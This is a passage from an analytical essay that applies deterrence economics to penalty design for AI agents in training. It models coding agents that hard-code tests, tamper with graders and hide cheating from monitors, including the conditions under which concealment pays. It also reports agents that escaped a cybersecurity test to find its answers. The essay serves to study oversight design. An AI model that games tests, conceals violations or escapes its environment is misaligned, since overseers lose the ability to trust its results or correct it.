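Whether to lower the penalty for theft depends partly on whether offenders switched to robbery. If they did, a lower penalty would draw some of them away from robbery, but if the law only deterred thieves, a lower penalty would bring back the thieves without preventing any robberies.

### Drivers who leave the scene

A drunk driver who has just hit someone has seconds to decide whether to commit a second offence by fleeing. A driver who stays will probably face a breath test, while one who flees may never be penalised, or may be caught only after the alcohol has left their body. Stricter penalties for drink-driving therefore give drivers more reason to flee, unless the penalty for fleeing rises as well.

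The economists Theroux and Umbeck studied an early case, an Ohio drink-driving law that made jail and licence suspension more likely. TIME magazine reported their main figures, which came from about 500,000 accidents between January 1982 and June 1983. Alcohol-related accidents fell by 20 percent, while hit-and-run accidents involving intoxicated drivers rose by 8 percent. The hit-and-run figure is hard to measure because nobody can test a driver who gets away, and the data cover only eighteen months.

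French and Gumus (2024), in *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?*, used a longer record, covering every fatal crash in the 50 states from 1982 to 2008. Nearly all the states lowered the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood from 0.10 to 0.08 percent in that period. Most did so to avoid losing federal highway money, which makes it less likely that they were reacting to their own hit-and-run deaths. French and Gumus compared each state's deaths before and after the change, allowing for national changes from year to year, separate trends in each state and other traffic laws. Hit-and-run deaths rose by 8.3 percent, or about 122 a year nationwide, while other traffic deaths did not change significantly. Their earlier analysis, covering 1990 to 2010, put the rise at 13 to 16 percent, so the estimate depends on the years and methods used.

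The rise fits the theory, but the study doesn't establish why it happened. French and Gumus had no data on the penalties that drivers faced in each state, either for drink-driving or for fleeing. The new limit also left the law unchanged for anyone above 0.10, so a change in penalties alone would have affected only drivers between the old and new limits. The increase came mainly from states that changed their laws late, under federal pressure. Starting in 2003, the federal government was asking states to run highly visible campaigns against drink-driving, and drivers may have been responding to those.

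We also can't tell from the lack of change in other traffic deaths whether drivers who would once have stayed at the scene were now leaving. The average state had about 2.5 more hit-and-run deaths a year, compared with more than 800 other traffic deaths. Even if all 2.5 would previously have been counted among the other deaths, that total would have fallen by only about 0.3 percent, too little to notice.

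Several states have since raised the penalty for fleeing. French and Gumus describe the law in Texas, where until 2013 a driver who killed someone while drunk faced up to 20 years for staying and up to 10 for leaving. Texas then made the two penalties equal, but the expected penalty for leaving is still lower because police identify only about half of drivers who flee, according to *Stay or Flee?* (Castriota and Tonin, 2019). If courts usually imposed the maximum sentence and convicted every drunk driver who stayed, a driver could expect 20 years for staying and 10 for leaving. The penalty for leaving would have to exceed 40 years to make staying the better choice.

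Castriota and Tonin tested whether drivers respond to such changes, using more than 4.5 million Italian accidents in which someone was injured or killed between 1996 and 2016. They used the dates when the clocks change to test the effect of the chance of being caught, because an hour of the evening commute that was light one week is dark the next, and witnesses find it harder to read a number plate in the dark. One more hour of darkness made drivers about 23 percent more likely to flee. A comparison of summer and winter evenings gave an increase of 14 to 18 percent.

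In 2003 Italy raised the maximum prison term for hit-and-run from 3 months to 12, and in 2016 it added at least a third to the sentence of a driver who fled after killing or seriously injuring someone, with a minimum of five years. Castriota and Tonin found no detectable drop in the share of drivers who fled during the 280 days after either change. They suggest that drivers in shock may not think about the length of a sentence, or that ordinary citizens fear going to prison at all much more than they fear a longer stay. The study can't rule out a slower response, but it suggests that a wider gap between penalties may not change a decision that people make in a few seconds.

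People who have experienced a graduated penalty may respond differently. Hansen (2014), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, compared drivers whose blood alcohol was just above a legal threshold with drivers just below it. Those just above the ordinary limit were 17 percent less likely to reoffend, and those just above the higher limit for aggravated drink-driving were a further 9 percent less likely. Hansen argues that penalties should keep rising with blood alcohol. His results don't show whether drivers who do reoffend drink less before driving.

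### After the first violation in an episode

An AI agent that has already broken a rule can face the same kind of choice as the driver. Suppose a coding agent has hard-coded one test and has more chances to cheat before the episode ends. The developer deducts a single penalty f from the episode's reward if the monitor catches at least one violation, however many there were. If the monitor catches each violation with probability p, independently of the others, it misses all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected penalty for n violations is then f × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ), and the n-th violation adds

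p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × f.

With p at 0.5 and f at 4, the first violation adds 2 to the expected penalty, the second adds 1 and the third adds 0.5. The amount falls because a further violation can change the penalty only if the monitor has missed all the earlier ones. The next table compares this single penalty with a penalty of 4 for each violation caught, assuming that each violation gains the agent 1 unit of reward.

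| Violations in the episode | Total gain | Net reward with one flat penalty of 4 | Net reward with a penalty of 4 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.125 | −5 |

Under the flat penalty, an agent with up to three chances to cheat does best by complying. With four or more, it does best by cheating every time, even though the expected penalty for a single violation is twice what the agent gains from it.

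The outcome of training can also depend on how often the agent cheats at the start. Suppose the agent has ten chances to cheat in each episode and takes each one with the same probability. Under the flat penalty, its average reward falls as that probability rises from zero to about 15 percent, and then climbs. A policy gradient method that makes small adjustments would push an agent that starts below 15 percent towards compliance, and one that starts above it towards cheating at every chance.

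If detection is already certain, a further violation adds nothing to the expected penalty, just as the sixth blow adds no punishment in Bentham's beating case. For example, if the agent's first violation is in a log that it cannot erase and that the monitor always reads, the agent could tamper with the grader for the rest of the episode without increasing its expected penalty.

The numbers are calculated on the assumption that the monitor's chance of catching one violation does not depend on whether it has caught another. But a monitor with a blind spot might catch either all violations of a certain kind or none. At the same average detection rate, the first violation would then add 2 to the expected penalty, and later ones would add nothing. If the monitor looked more closely as violations accumulated, the expected penalty added by each new violation would fall more slowly.

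The same problem can arise in safe reinforcement learning, a field that trains agents to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called cost, below some limit. Some of its benchmarks record only whether a violation occurred. If a benchmark makes one such record per episode and the simulator detects every violation, those after the first add no cost. If it instead makes a yes-or-no record at every time step and adds up the results, later violations add to the cost, but serious ones add no more per step than minor ones. A robot that brushes against a barrier for five steps would receive a cost of 5, while one that knocks someone over in a single step would receive a cost of 1.

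Raising the penalty per unit of cost doesn't fix bad spacing, because it multiplies every penalty by the same factor. Recording only whether each episode contained a violation doesn't show whether violations get worse. Two agents that each break a rule in 20 percent of episodes get the same score, even if one stops after a minor violation and the other goes on to tamper with the grader.

### How to make further violations costly

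The simplest remedy is to penalize each violation separately, as in the last column of the table, so that each one adds 2 to the expected penalty. But a limit on the total deduction brings the problem back. If the developer never deducts more than 8 in an episode, an agent that has been caught twice can keep committing violations without further penalty.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one violation. If the penalty is 4 for each file altered, an agent has a reason to put all its cheating into one file. The penalty therefore has to depend on how serious each violation is as well as on how many there are. Penalizing only the most serious violation in the episode is a partial solution. With penalties of 4, 6 and 8, an agent that has hard-coded a test would still face a larger penalty for tampering with the grader, but it could hard-code the remaining tests with no further penalty.

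Credit for stopping gives the agent something to lose after a violation. Suppose detection is certain, the penalty is 4, and the developer returns 1.5 of it if the agent commits no further violation. An agent that continues loses the 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would gain from one more violation. But the credit also reduces the penalty for a single violation to 2.5, which must still exceed the gain from the first violation. The full penalty therefore has to exceed the gain from starting plus the gain from continuing. If the agent could still commit several more violations, the credit would have to exceed their combined gain, or the developer would have to return it in instalments.

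A developer can instead end the episode as soon as the monitor catches a violation. This removes the opportunity for later violations, so it works even on an agent that no penalty would deter. It is less effective if the monitor reports late, because the agent can continue in the meantime.

Ending the episode also acts as a penalty, since the agent loses the reward it could still have earned. This penalty shrinks as the episode goes on, to almost nothing at the last step. If each of ten steps is worth 0.5, an agent stopped after the second step loses 4, and one stopped after the ninth loses 0.5. If the remaining steps would lower the agent's total reward, for instance because the developer deducts a little for each step taken, the agent benefits from an early end and may break a rule to get it.

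### Pricing agents and penalties that grow with the overcharge

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under penalty schedules that differ only in spacing and then measured which violations remained. The predictions about coding agents are therefore derived rather than experimentally tested. The closest experiment involves language models that set prices.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) starts from economist Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of a cartel that might be caught. According to Garra, Harrington found that fixed fines alone do not affect the price the cartel eventually settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A fixed fine is the same at any price, so a cartel that it has failed to deter has no reason to charge less, unless a lower price reduces the chance of being caught. Damages, however, rise with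 each price increase. They are a form of marginal deterrence in which violations vary continuously instead of falling into separate tiers.

In the experiment, two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 sold competing products for 300 rounds. They could not communicate, but each saw the prices from recent rounds and kept written notes. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise their combined profit, was 1.93. When one version of the instructions told the agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability, they overcharged without being told to collude.

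Garra then deducted damages from the profit figures that the agents saw. Each agent's deduction was the chance of detection multiplied by a running total of its recent overcharges. The agents were never told the formula, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. In a separate condition, Garra warned the agents in their instructions that a regulator was watching for high prices, but deducted nothing. The table gives the averages over the last 50 rounds.

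| Condition | Average price | Position between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Damages deducted | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

With different instructions, which reminded the agents that they would sell more at lower prices, average prices were slightly below the competitive level in all three conditions, so there was little overcharging to deter.

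The formula penalised large overcharges much more than small ones. If both agents held a steady monopoly price, each would earn about 34 per round before the deduction and about 17 after it, compared with 22 at the competitive price. A moderate overcharge would still earn more than the competitive price, with each agent keeping about 27 at a price about 40 percent of the way to the monopoly level. The agents ended well below that point, so the results don't suggest that they found the most profitable price the schedule allowed. Each could also gain by undercutting the other, which may have lowered prices further.

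The experiment does not isolate the effect of spacing. Garra did not include a fixed fine, so we can't compare graduated damages with a flat penalty of similar average size. The chance of detection also rose with the price, from 2 percent for small overcharges to 66 percent at a steady monopoly price. Either this increase or the growing damages could explain the lower prices. Each condition had only seven runs, all with one model, and the significance tests compared the two sets of instructions, not the regulators.

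The agents adjusted their prices in response to the profits recorded in their prompts, not through a training penalty that changed the model's weights. The result shows that a language model can lower its prices when overcharging becomes less profitable, even if it has no information about the cause. A version with a fixed fine that deducted the same amount on average would test whether the gradation itself makes a difference.

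## How should a penalty change with the chance of detection?

When violations become harder to detect, the penalty has to rise in proportion for the expected penalty to stay the same. If a violation does harm h and the monitor catches it with probability p, the expected penalty pf equals the harm when

f = h / p.

The multiplier rule, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Bentham and Becker, sets the penalty at h/p, where h is the harm and p is the chance of detection. A violation that does 10 units of harm calls for a penalty of 20 if the monitor catches half of all cases, and 200 if it catches one in twenty. Matching the expected penalty to the harm makes sense if the agent's gain counts as a benefit, as it did for Becker. A developer who gives that gain no weight can use the same formula, but with h as an expected penalty large enough to outweigh the gain.

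Real penalties often fall far short of the rule. Polinsky and Shavell report that American tax authorities audited 1.7 percent of individual returns in 1995, so under the rule the multiplier would have been about 59. But the usual penalty was only 20 percent of the unpaid tax, so someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to lose about two cents. For drunk driving, they cite estimates that put the expected harm at $47.77 and the expected fine at $12.82, although drivers may also face lawsuits from their victims.

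Applying the rule to each tier separately also spaces the tiers correctly, because the expected penalties of two violations then differ by exactly the difference in harm. An agent therefore moves up a tier only if its additional gain exceeds the additional harm. The next table returns to the coding agent, which gains 1, 1.5 or 2 from its three ways of cheating. The developer wants expected penalties of 2, 3 and 4, and the more serious violations are harder to detect.

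| Violation | Expected penalty wanted | Chance of detection | Penalty under the rule | Expected penalty if the cap is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes a test | 2 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| Edits the test file | 3 | 40% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Tampers with the grader | 4 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |

If penalties are capped at F, the rule works only when p is at least h/F, which is 50 percent for tampering. At the 20 percent chance of detection in the table, tampering is the gravest of the three violations but has the lowest expected penalty. A developer who looked only at the penalties (4, 7.5 and 8) would not notice, because they still rise with gravity.

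One way to stay under the cap is to penalise a risky act instead of waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A fine imposed only after a rupture must be $10 million, while a fine for using the tank need only be $1 million, which the owner is more likely to be able to pay. Similarly, if a log records any attempt to write to the grading program, a developer could penalise the attempt instead of waiting for someone to discover a false score.

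### Dividing a training penalty by the chance of detection

A policy gradient method multiplies each episode's reward by the change in the weights that would make the agent's actions more probable, then averages the results. The average update therefore depends on a deduction only through the deduction's average size. If the monitor catches a violation with probability p and the developer deducts h/p for each one caught, the average deduction per violation is h, so the average update is the same as if the monitor caught every violation and the developer deducted h.

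Dividing the penalty by the chance of detection is a form of what statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. If a survey reaches only one in twenty members of a group, each respondent counts for twenty people. The correction works only if the chance of detection is the same however the agent carries out the violation. If the monitor catches careless tampering more often than careful tampering, careless tampering will have a higher expected penalty.

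The price of the correction is noise. The deduction is h/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its variance is

h²/p − h² = h²(1 − p)/p.

The next table shows what this means for h = 1. The last column gives the number of violations a developer would have to sample to bring the standard error of the average deduction down to 0.1.

| Chance of detection | Deduction when caught | Variance | Chance that eight violations all escape | Violations needed |
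|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 100 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 17% | 400 |
| 5% | 20 | 19 | 66% | 1,900 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 92% | 9,900 |

Training usually compares far fewer attempts at a time. GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, samples a small group of attempts at the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Suppose the agent tampers with the grader in four of eight attempts, tampering gains it 0.5, and the monitor catches 5 percent of cases. In 81 percent of such groups the monitor catches nothing, and the update makes tampering more probable. In the others, a deduction of 20 pushes strongly against tampering. The average update still discourages tampering, but if the agent keeps tampering in half its attempts, there is a 13 percent chance that ten groups in a row contain no deduction.

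The large deduction may also have less effect than its size suggests. Many training methods limit how far one batch can change the probability of an action. This limit shrinks the rare, large push against tampering more than the frequent, small pushes towards it, so the average is no longer correct. Larger groups reduce the noise only slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) notes that random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many attempts.

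### False accusations

Monitors also flag honest attempts. If they do so with probability q, an honest attempt has an expected penalty of qf, and a violation adds only (p − q)f to that. The multiplier rule then becomes f = h/(p − q). With p at 0.5, q at 0.1 and h at 1, the penalty must be 2.5, and an honest attempt loses 0.25 on average. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.04, the penalty must be 100, and an honest attempt loses 4 on average.

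If the monitor flags honest attempts and violations equally often, no penalty can change which one the agent prefers. If it flags honest attempts more often, a larger penalty makes violations more attractive relative to honest attempts.

Studies of automated graders have tested how much this difference matters. In these studies, the thing to detect is a wrong answer, and "false positive" has the opposite meaning, a wrong answer that earns reward. Rad and colleagues derived that when the grader's verdict is the only reward, accuracy rises if p − q is positive, the model learns nothing if it is zero, and accuracy falls if it is negative. When p − q is 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. They then trained a small language model to write Python programs, using deliberately corrupted verdicts, and accuracy switched between rising and falling at zero, as predicted.

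The prediction that any positive difference between p and q is enough does not apply when the violation itself benefits the agent. If tampering gains the agent 0.8 and (p − q)f is only 0.5, more training will not help, because the average update favours tampering.

Even for graders, p − q doesn't predict everything. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit can stall or ruin it. In one of those studies, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the grader reversed its verdicts on 30 percent of questions, although p − q was still 0.4. With p − q fixed at 0.3, code accuracy also varied with the kind of error. It reached 16.0 when the grader mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by rewarding wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for a perfect grader.

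Gupta and Joshi also report error rates for two graders of mathematics answers. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones, which gives a multiplier of 1.1. A language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, which gives a multiplier of 2.

The closest published test of the multiplier applies it to rewards rather than to penalties for breaking rules. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) divided the reward by the equivalent of p − q and proved that this recovers the average gradient of a perfect grader. The proof covers a version of GRPO that does not rescale rewards within each group, since rescaling would cancel the correction. They estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training questions.

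The correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5 to 59.2 percent, with a grader that accepted 2 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of correct ones. On programming tasks, where the grader accepted 53 percent of wrong answers and rejected 23 percent of correct ones, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the same error rates to every question, so their correction multiplied the whole reward signal by a constant. This mainly increased the reward's weight relative to the training term that kept the model close to its original behaviour. The added weight may be why the Llama model, in a test with artificial errors, did better with corrected rewards (71.0 percent) than with error-free ones (65.7 percent). The results show that it can help to restore the weight of a diluted signal, as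 the multiplier is meant to do. They don't show what happens when a rare, very large deduction must offset the gain from cheating.

Setting the multiplier also requires knowing p and q. El Mansouri and colleagues derived a formula for how many labelled examples are enough to estimate p − q. For an estimate within 10 percent of the true value with 95 percent confidence, it gives about 3,500 examples each of right and wrong answers when p − q is 0.5, and about 350,000 of each when it is 0.05. The multiplier is therefore harder to estimate for a monitor that needs a large one.

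The estimate can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. A developer who kept the weaker model's multiplier would impose only a quarter of the intended expected penalty on the stronger model.

False accusations can also distort honest work, because monitors tend to wrongly flag particular kinds of innocent behaviour and the agent learns to avoid those. An equal deduction from every honest attempt would preserve their ranking. Gupta and Joshi mention models that began answering in Chinese because a checker wrongly rejected answers in English. Similarly, a coding agent that loses reward for legitimate repairs to a test file may learn to leave broken tests alone.

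A monitor can also detect a violation but assign it to the wrong tier. Suppose it catches hard-coding and tampering each half the time, the penalties are 4 and 8, and it mistakes one for the other in a share m of the cases it catches. The spacing between the expected penalties falls from 2 to 2 × (1 − 2m). If m is 30 percent, the spacing is 0.8, less than the additional gain of 1 from tampering, so an agent that is going to commit one of the two violations would choose tampering. To prevent this, the developer would need to classify violations more accurately or widen the gap between the two penalties.

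### More detection or a larger penalty?

For an agent that responds only to the expected penalty, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The choice between them depends on how much of a burden each imposes and who bears it.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) modelled a firm, such as a lender, that screens applicants. An applicant can qualify honestly, for example by earning a credential, or fake a feature such as reported assets. In their example, the credential costs 0.6, faking the assets costs 0.2, and an applicant caught faking loses 2. If the firm detects 5 percent of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential.

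The firm's audits also flag some honest applicants, in proportion to how much it audits. Once detection is high enough to deter faking, further audits can only harm honest applicants, who eventually stop applying. The best amount of auditing is therefore the least that deters faking, if deterring it is worth the false accusations.

Many combinations of detection and penalty achieve that deterrence. Detection costs money, and more of it means more false accusations, which cost the firm qualified applicants. A private firm therefore chooses the largest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible, as in Becker's model. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti then count the suffering of the wrongly accused, which they assume grows with the square of the penalty. The best loss L for a person who is caught becomes

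L = √(2(s + c) / (k × s)),

where s is the share of all applicants the firm would wrongly flag at full detection, c is the cost of full detection, and k is the weight given to the suffering. With values from one of their illustrations, L is about 4.8 and the firm should detect 18 percent of fakes. A firm that ignores the suffering would choose the cap of 8 and detect 11 percent.

The formula doesn't include the gain from faking, so when faking becomes more tempting, society should increase detection and leave the penalty unchanged. This result depends on how suffering grows with the penalty. If doubling the penalty made each accusation only twice as bad, harsher penalties would do no additional harm overall, because there would be proportionally fewer accusations, and the maximal penalty would be best for society as well.

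In training, noise plays a similar role to that suffering. If the developer keeps pf equal to h, the variance of the deduction is hf − h², which rises with the penalty. Suppose full detection costs c and each unit of variance costs v in slower or less reliable training. Leaving aside false accusations, the total cost is

c × h/f + v × (hf − h²),

which is smallest when f = √(c/v), as long as this is at least h. Again h drops out. With c at 1 and v at 0.01, the best penalty is 10 for every tier, and expected penalties of 2, 3 and 4 require detection rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent. If detection becomes cheaper and c falls to 0.16, the best penalty is 4, with detection rates of 50, 75 and 100 percent.

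This matches Shavell's result that penalties should be equal when the authorities can look for each act separately.

The chance of detection can rise through more audits or a more accurate monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of violations and 10 percent of honest attempts, but reads only a tenth of the transcripts. Then p is 0.08, q is 0.01, and the penalty for h = 1 is about 14. If the monitor reads every transcript, the penalty falls to about 1.4, which removes most of the noise. Only a more accurate monitor would reduce the average loss for an honest attempt, which is 0.14 in both cases because reading every transcript produces ten times as many false flags, each with a tenth of the penalty.

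Raising the penalty is reasonable when detection is already fairly likely, false accusations are rare and the penalty is still below its cap. Otherwise, more or better detection is usually worthwhile, and developers have a reason to maintain it even after violations seem to have stopped.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an authority that learns about violations only by looking for them, while the opportunities to commit them come and go. If the authority audits only when its current data justify the immediate cost, it does no better in the long run than if it ignored the data. The best policy never stops auditing completely, and it reduces violations because agents know that the authority wants the information. That advantage disappears if the agents can see the same data as the authority.

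### Why certainty deters people more than severity

Research on crime also favours detection, but for reasons that only partly apply to an agent in training. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He considers five studies of imprisonment convincing. One, a randomised trial, found that the threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Another found that people with two strikes under California's three-strikes law had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one. The other three found no clear deterrent effect from longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, or from the harsher penalties that young people face when they become legal adults. Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence deters few additional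 crimes.

The evidence that a higher chance of punishment deters crime comes mainly from studies of policing, because some of the older statistics are unreliable. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, explain that early researchers measured the certainty of punishment by dividing prison admissions by recorded crimes. If a state recorded too many crimes, its crime rate looked too high and its certainty too low, so the two could appear related even if certainty deterred nobody. Studies of police numbers avoid this particular error, and they consistently find less crime where there are more police.

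Durlauf and Nagin show that in Becker's model, a small chance of a long sentence deters people who dislike risk more than a large chance of a short one, if the expected sentence is the same. To explain why certainty deters more than severity, Becker concluded that offenders must like risk. A method that maximises average reward is risk-neutral, so neither certainty nor severity has more effect on it as long as their product is the same.

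Impatience could also explain the pattern, because a longer sentence adds years in the distant future. For someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a 20-year sentence is only about 39 percent worse than a 10-year one. A training penalty, by contrast, usually arrives all at once. Some training methods discount later rewards, but they shrink a late deduction by the same factor whatever its size, so doubling the penalty still doubles its effect.

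People may also misjudge the odds of being caught. An agent in training doesn't need to estimate them, since the deductions it receives reflect the real rate. But when detection is rare, a short training run can be similarly misleading. At a detection rate of 1 percent, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 violations in a row go unpunished. In a small sample, then, raising the chance of detection does have an advantage over raising the penalty.

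Nagin's own explanation is that arrest itself harms people, whatever the sentence, because they lose the respect of friends and family or their place in the community. If this extra loss is s, the expected penalty is p(f + s), and doubling p increases it more than doubling f does. An ordinary deduction involves no extra loss, but a developer can add one by ending the episode when the monitor catches a violation. If the agent then loses 3 units of future reward on top of a deduction of 1, doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected penalty, while doubling the deduction raises it by only a quarter.

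## When does a penalty teach an agent to hide violations?

An agent that faces a penalty can commit fewer violations, or it can commit as many as before and make them harder to detect. Economists call the second response avoidance, and for people it takes time, money and effort. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that because avoidance uses up these resources, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. This is another answer to Becker's puzzle about maximal penalties.

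Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, describe the offender's choice in a model based on Malik's. Someone who has decided to offend picks the avoidance effort x that minimises

p(x) × f + x,

where f is the penalty and p(x) is the chance of detection, which falls as effort rises, but by less and less. The offender keeps adding effort until one more unit of it saves only one unit of expected penalty. With a larger f, each reduction in the chance of detection saves more, so the offender puts more effort into hiding.

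Suppose the chance of detection is p(x) = 0.5/(1 + x), where x is the effort an offender puts into hiding. If the penalty is 8, the offender does best with an effort of 1, which lowers the chance of detection from 50 to 25 percent. If the penalty is 32, the offender does best with an effort of 3, and the chance falls to 12.5 percent. Quadrupling the penalty therefore only doubles the expected penalty, from 2 to 4. The offender's total loss, including effort, rises from 3 to 7, so the larger penalty deters more people, but those who still offend are half as likely to be caught.

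A larger penalty can increase crime if the authorities respond by investigating less. Friehe and Miceli show that this can happen when offenders' efforts to avoid detection make investigation less productive. The chance of detection can then fall by more than the penalty has risen. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, also conclude that either harsher punishment or more enforcement may lead to more crime when offenders can avoid detection. Similarly, a developer who cuts back on monitoring because the monitor is flagging fewer violations could cause more violations.

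### A model of concealed cheating

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agent that learns from reward. In each episode, the agent receives one task, which may be impossible to solve honestly, and takes one of four actions. It can work honestly, which costs e and earns a reward of 1 if the task is solvable. If the task is unsolvable, the agent gives up and earns nothing. It can also cheat openly at a cost of k, cheat and conceal it at a cost of k + c, or report that the task cannot be done.

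The monitor catches open cheating with probability D and concealed cheating with a lower probability d. The agent may not know whether a task is solvable, so w is the agent's learned estimate of the probability that a task of this kind is unsolvable. The penalty in the basic model is mild because the agent loses only the reward for any cheating that the monitor catches.

| Action | Average payoff before the penalty | Average payoff under the penalty |
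|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | (1 − w)(1 − e) | (1 − w)(1 − e) |
| Cheats openly | 1 − k | 1 − D − k |
| Cheats and conceals it | 1 − k − c | 1 − d − k − c |
| Reports that the task cannot be done | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, concealment costs c and brings no benefit, so open cheating pays better. On a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating if two conditions hold. The first is

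D − d > c,

which means that concealment costs less than the expected penalty it avoids. This is the spacing condition applied to two versions of the same violation. Both versions carry the same penalty, but the concealed one has a lower expected penalty. The second condition is

d < 1 − c − k,

which means that concealed cheating still pays more than giving up. If cheating and concealment cost little, this condition fails only when the monitor catches nearly all concealed cheating.

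In Hochberg's example, the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 10 percent of concealed cheating. Honest work subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff, cheating subtracts 0.01 and concealment subtracts another 0.02. The first condition holds easily because concealment lowers the chance of being caught by 0.8, far more than the 0.02 it subtracts. The second condition would fail only if the monitor caught more than 97 percent of concealed cheating. On an unsolvable task, open cheating yields 0.09, concealed cheating yields 0.87 and giving up yields 0.

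The same penalty works well on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, where honest work pays 0.95. Honest work becomes less attractive as the agent becomes less sure of success, and concealed cheating pays more once w exceeds

1 − (1 − d − k − c)/(1 − e),

which is about 8 percent in the example. Hochberg assumes that 30 percent of tasks are unsolvable. An agent that cannot tell which ones they are would therefore end up cheating covertly on every task, including those it could have solved.

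A developer would not see the problem from the monitor's figures. In the version where the agent can tell the two kinds of task apart, the share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29 to 3 percent after the penalty begins, while concealed cheating settles at 30 percent of episodes. In simulations where the agent cannot tell them apart, nearly all work becomes honest before concealed cheating takes over. A developer who stopped checking during the honest phase would conclude that the penalty had worked.

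Impossible tasks are common enough to matter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems to look for the answers. Hochberg reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones no OpenAI model had solved before, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board. The incident does not show that training against a monitor had taught the agents to conceal anything.

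### Why a larger fine favours concealment

Besides withholding the reward, a developer could deduct a fine φ, measured in units of the reward, from every episode the monitor flags. The first condition then becomes (1 + φ)(D − d) > c. Since the monitor catches open cheating more often than concealed cheating, raising the fine lowers the expected reward from open cheating more and increases the advantage of concealment.

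The fine also makes concealed cheating less attractive than giving up, but only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest behaviour. The next table uses the values from Hochberg's example for an unsolvable task. The last column assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest episodes.

| Fine | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Giving up, no false flags | Giving up, 5% false flags |
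|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −4.41 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −8.91 | −0.13 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 20 | −17.91 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.00 |

Concealed cheating is worth 0.87 without a fine. The monitor catches it one time in ten, so each unit of fine lowers its value by 0.1, and the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward before the agent does better by giving up. If the monitor also falsely flags 5 percent of the episodes in which the agent gives up, each unit of fine lowers the value of giving up by 0.05. Each unit then reduces the advantage of cheating by only 0.05, so the fine must exceed 17.4 times the reward.

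The multiplier rule gives the same answer if the developer uses the chance of detecting concealed cheating, which is 0.1. Concealed cheating gains the agent 0.97 before any penalty, and 0.97/0.1 is 9.7, which is the lost reward of 1 plus the fine of 8.7. But a developer who had tested the monitor only on open cheating would divide 0.99 by 0.9, get 1.1, and set the fine at 0.1. The developer couldn't detect this mistake from a low number of flags, which could mean either that cheating is rare or that the monitor is missing most of it.

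Adding monitors reduces the fine needed to deter concealed cheating. Three independent monitors that each catch 10 percent of concealed cheating would together catch about 27 percent, and a fine of 2.6 would be enough. But if the monitors share a blind spot, adding more eventually stops helping.

A developer could also treat concealment as a more serious tier of violation with its own penalty. In the example, a penalty of 8.8 for concealed cheating and 1 for open cheating would make the two equally attractive. With any penalty above 8.8 for concealed cheating, an undeterred agent would cheat openly, and the monitor would detect it nine times out of ten. This requires a monitor that can distinguish concealed cheating from open cheating once it has detected it. Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* compares punishing avoidance afterwards with regulating it in advance, for example by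 taxing it, and finds that regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid detection. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be changing the environment to make concealment harder, such as by keeping a log that the agent cannot edit.

### Withdrawing the reward and paying for reports

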